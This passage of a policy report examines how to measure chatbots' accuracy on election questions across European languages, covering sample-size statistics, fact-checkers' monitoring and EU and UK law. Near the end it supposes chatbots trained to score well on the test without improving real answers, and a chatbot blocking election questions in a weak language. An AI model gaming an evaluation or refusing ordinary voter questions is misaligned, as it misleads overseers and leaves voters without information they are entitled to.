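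The team should collect answers from the app or website that the public uses. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead used developer interfaces (APIs) to put claims it was checking to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. It counted 39 major errors in the five months from February 2026. OpenAI replied that this wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. Full Fact couldn't settle the dispute because outsiders can't tell which version the apps use.

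Account settings may also matter. States United tested ChatGPT with a free account, and tested Google's AI answers both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic sites. An Estonian test could use addresses in Estonia and in Finland, where many Estonians live. Running the same test through the API in parallel would still help to identify refusals caused by an election filter.

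The published results should list accurate answers, incomplete answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Hedges should have their own column, so that a correct answer with advice to check the official website counts as both accurate and hedged.

A full round of tests every three months would be enough for most purposes, with a short weekly check before an election. A dozen prompts a week would have revealed the sharp drop in how often Copilot blocked English questions in 2024, which researchers discovered only by chance.

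### How many questions the test needs

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the gap that the test is meant to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of accurate answers in the two languages, a standard approximation is

answers per language = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent gap to 5%. The value 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real gap of the assumed size.

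A tester needs about 140 independent answers per language to distinguish the 71% for English in ISD's test from the 55% for Spanish (7.84 × (0.206 + 0.248) ÷ 0.16²). If the Spanish rate were 66%, the tester would need about 1,350 per language, because the gap would shrink from 16 points to 5 and the formula divides by the square of the gap.

De la Fuente and colleagues used 150 ordinary voter questions per model and language, barely enough to detect a gap of 16 points. Detecting a smaller gap would take more questions, but nobody could write 1,350 truly different ones about voting in Estonia.

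After the first few runs, adding a new question improves an accuracy estimate much more than repeating the existing ones. Suppose a team asks 100 questions ten times each, and the correlation between answers to the same question, ρ, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 180 independent ones. Asking each question only three times would give the equivalent of 150 independent answers, and further repetition could never raise that number above 200.

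A paired test makes better use of each question. Suppose a chatbot is right 71% of the time in English and 66% in Estonian, with these invented results:

| | Right in Estonian | Wrong in Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 61% | 10% |
| Wrong in English | 5% | 24% |

Only the questions with different outcomes in the two languages, 15% of the total, show which language does better. If e is the share right only in English and f the share right only in Estonian, then

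questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (e + f − (e − f)²) ÷ (e − f)²

Here the result is 7.84 × 0.1475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 460 questions, a third of the earlier number. Fewer questions are needed because the chatbot tends to get the same ones right in both languages. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, the formula would give 1,350 again. The chatbot in this example has a consistency of 80%, about the same as GPT-5.5 on the *INCLUDE-2.0* questions about particular places.

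With 460 questions, the team would expect the chatbot to get 46 right only in English and 23 right only in Estonian. McNemar's test, the usual method for such paired results, divides the difference between these two counts by the square root of their sum: 23 ÷ √69 = 2.8. This is above 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

Even 460 questions may be too many for a small team. The team could combine the new questions from several rounds, or aim to detect only larger gaps. About 130 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 10 points if the answers overlapped to a similar extent.

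Testing many languages also produces false alarms. A European body that compared the EU's 23 other official languages with English would get about one per round, on average, even if there were no gaps. A stricter threshold would prevent most of these but require nearly twice as many questions. It would take fewer questions to retest a flagged language, using new questions, before announcing that it has a problem.

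### Monitoring that already exists

Full Fact's benchmark comes closest to this design. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first in a series of reports the charity plans to publish over the next year, covers 22 questions that its staff coded by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

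The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied everywhere. One model gave an incoherent answer. Daily questioning can reveal errors that come and go, whereas Demos tested chatbots on a single day before the Scottish election.

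Full Fact could extend the test to Welsh, but 22 questions wouldn't be enough to measure a language gap precisely. If repeated answers to the same question have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, repeating the questions any number of times would provide no more information than 44 independent answers per language. Without pairing answers by question across languages, that could detect a gap of nearly 30 percentage points but not a smaller one. Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full, which would let other researchers add languages and reuse the coding.

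Other projects use parts of this design. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims from the news, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. Regular audits like this show whether chatbots resist misinformation, but they show little about whether chatbots get registration deadlines right. MJRC's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* had experts in 15 countries score answers on subjects including social policy and welfare. A benefits test needs the same kind of local expertise and a list of exact rules to check.

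Chatbot companies presumably test their products in many languages, but they publish little about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have released scores on a general knowledge test translated into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but no smaller European language. None of the large companies appears to publish the accuracy of its chatbot's election answers in Latvian, Estonian or Hungarian.

### Getting a wrong answer corrected

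An election authority that finds a wrong deadline in a chatbot's answer has no simple way to get it corrected. The EU's Digital Services Act has a procedure for reporting illegal content and gives priority to reports from approved organisations called trusted flaggers, but a wrong deadline usually isn't illegal.

Publishing a clear correction sometimes fixes chatbots' errors. Full Fact asked the models its questions again after publishing its articles. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window, or about a mislabelled Green Party video, now gave the right answer. However, 6 of the 39 errors came after publication. Two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth as real. Grok corrected a quotation falsely attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

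These were mostly claims about pictures and news, and the articles were in English. A correction published in Estonian might not change chatbots' answers in Russian. An election office could improve its chances of correcting the answers by publishing a short, dated page in each language its voters use, stating the current rule and that the old one has ended. It should also check that its website doesn't block the chatbot companies' search programs, and then ask the chatbots the question again in every language, with several wordings.

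A direct feed of official data, like the one from Democracy Works in the United States, would prevent some of these errors. A similar feed from Europe's election authorities could serve all languages, provided the chatbot translated the rules correctly. For the remaining errors, each company could name a contact to whom election authorities can report them, and publish a log showing the language of each report and how long the company took to respond. Outsiders could then see whether companies take longer to correct errors in Latvian than in German.

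### European and British law in December 2026

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, and pay for independent audits. The assessments must take account of regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state. A company that studied election risks only in English would therefore struggle to comply.

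The strictest rules apply only after the European Commission has formally designated a service. It designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function alone. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

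| Product | Position under the strictest DSA rules |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with web search | designated; must comply by January 2027 |
| ChatGPT without web search | uncertain |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | probably covered as parts of Google Search |
| Gemini app | apparently not designated |
| Copilot answers in Bing | probably covered as part of Bing |
| Claude | apparently not designated |

The Commission designated Google Search and Bing as very large online search engines under the DSA in April 2023 (European Commission, *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines*, 2023). It has indicated that large AI models could also fall under the DSA if a designated service includes them, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. That would cover AI summaries in Google Search but not the separate Gemini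 app. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service in this class, so the Gemini app wasn't in it at the end of August, and the Commission doesn't appear to have added it since.

The classification of ChatGPT as a search engine leaves open how much of its use the DSA covers. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, had argued that it combines a search engine with a platform. The Next Web summarises an argument in Politico that treating it as a platform might have implied that its answers were other people's content, for which platforms have some legal protection. As a search engine, ChatGPT probably falls under the DSA when a voter asks for the names of local candidates, but Politico reported that most of its conversations would remain largely uncovered.

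If so, the rules that apply to a Latvian voter's question could depend on whether ChatGPT searches the web to answer it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could still be covered, because the risk assessment must include a service's "related systems" and the chat function could qualify as one. They also note that the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission will have to clarify the point as it supervises OpenAI.

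The most useful change for researchers may be access to data. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, researchers approved by a national regulator can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. They could ask OpenAI for its refusal rates in Latvian and English, the share of questions that lead to a search, or any accuracy tests it has run by language. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news publishers.

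Article 40(12) gives a wider group, including researchers at non-profits, access to data that is publicly available on a service. How this applies to a chatbot is less clear, because an answer doesn't exist until someone asks the question. If the right covers sending automated questions, companies would have to allow testing that their technical barriers have often disrupted.

The public may have to wait until spring 2028 for OpenAI's own assessment if OpenAI follows the timing of the first companies under the DSA, which published their reports about 15 months after their duties began. OpenAI could publish earlier than the law requires, as Google did with its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025).

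The Commission's election guidelines of April 2024 contain the most specific advice on accuracy. They recommend that very large services base AI answers about elections on official sources as far as possible, and that they measure and keep monitoring the accuracy of those answers. They also encourage contact with national authorities and attention to local languages. The guidelines aren't binding, though a company that ignores them may have to show that its own measures work equally well. They don't require companies to publish accuracy figures.

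The EU's AI Act adds little on this subject. Its rules for general-purpose models cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, the assessment and reduction of systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But the code of practice that helps companies comply focuses on four dangers, which include cyberattacks and loss of control over AI but not wrong answers to voters. Stanusch and colleagues also conclude that the Act doesn't address information-related risks.

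The law professor Natali Helberger says in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that the DSA could require OpenAI to explain how it moderates the model's output, which the AI Act doesn't explicitly cover. Such an explanation could show whether an election filter works differently in Greek and English.

British law offers less. The Online Safety Act applies to chatbots that search the web, but its main duties concern illegal content and the protection of children, and don't cover an unintentional error about a registration deadline. The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and party finance in the UK, has no powers over the accuracy of chatbots' answers, so it has called for new ones. Local Government Lawyer reports that Demos also wants the government to close this gap. Researchers in Wales also have no equivalent of the DSA's right to request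 data.

### Whether to require accuracy figures for each language

Stanusch and colleagues argue that the large differences they found between languages call for coherent rules and scrutiny. One way to provide them would be a law requiring companies to publish the accuracy of their chatbots' election answers in every language. The DSA already similarly requires very large platforms such as Facebook to report how accurate their automated content moderation is in each official EU language. This requirement doesn't apply to search engines, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT.

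A rough calculation suggests that large companies could afford this monitoring, although cost is the most obvious objection to it. A test of 200 questions in two languages on four chatbots produces 1,600 answers. If each takes five minutes to judge, that is about 133 hours of work. Repeating the test every three months for each of 23 languages would occupy about seven full-time coders, plus the people who write the questions and maintain the ground truth. A small developer or a single Estonian university would find this much harder to afford, so the duty should apply only to the largest services, which could share the cost. Finding enough qualified coders may be a bigger problem than the expense.

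Companies might also train their chatbots to do well on the test without improving other answers. Secret new questions make this harder, especially if an independent body writes them and collects the answers itself. According to Full Fact, the chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there is now broad agreement on independent audits, and that the auditors shouldn't be embedded in the companies.

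A company with poor results in Latvian could respond by blocking election questions in that language, which would be cheaper than improving the answers. Publishing refusals alongside errors would reveal this but not prevent it, so the regulator should treat a sharp rise in refusals in one language as a problem in itself.

A more serious concern is that a government that decides which answers are correct could use the test to push chatbots towards its own account of politics. The risk is greatest in countries where the ruling party controls the election authority. A reporting duty should therefore cover only matters with a definite answer in published law or official records, such as deadlines, eligibility and the names on the ballot. It should leave out whether an election is fair or which party has the better pension policy. The testers should publish the answers they treat as correct, with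 sources, so that journalists and opposition parties can challenge them.

Some disputes remain. A court may be reviewing an election rule, or a government may have disqualified a candidate on doubtful grounds. An accurate answer then gives the official position and mentions the dispute, and the coding rules should allow for that.

With these limits, the case for publishing figures is strong. Voters and election offices could see which chatbots work in their language, and companies would have a reason to improve the weak ones. A legal minimum for accuracy, with fines for missing it, would be premature. If a chatbot answers 70% of 150 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 77%, so a regulator couldn't be sure whether it met a standard of 75%.

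If the reporting duty covered only the EU's official languages, companies wouldn't have to report on Basque or Catalan, or on Russian in Estonia and Latvia. A better rule would cover any language in which an election authority or benefits office already serves the public.
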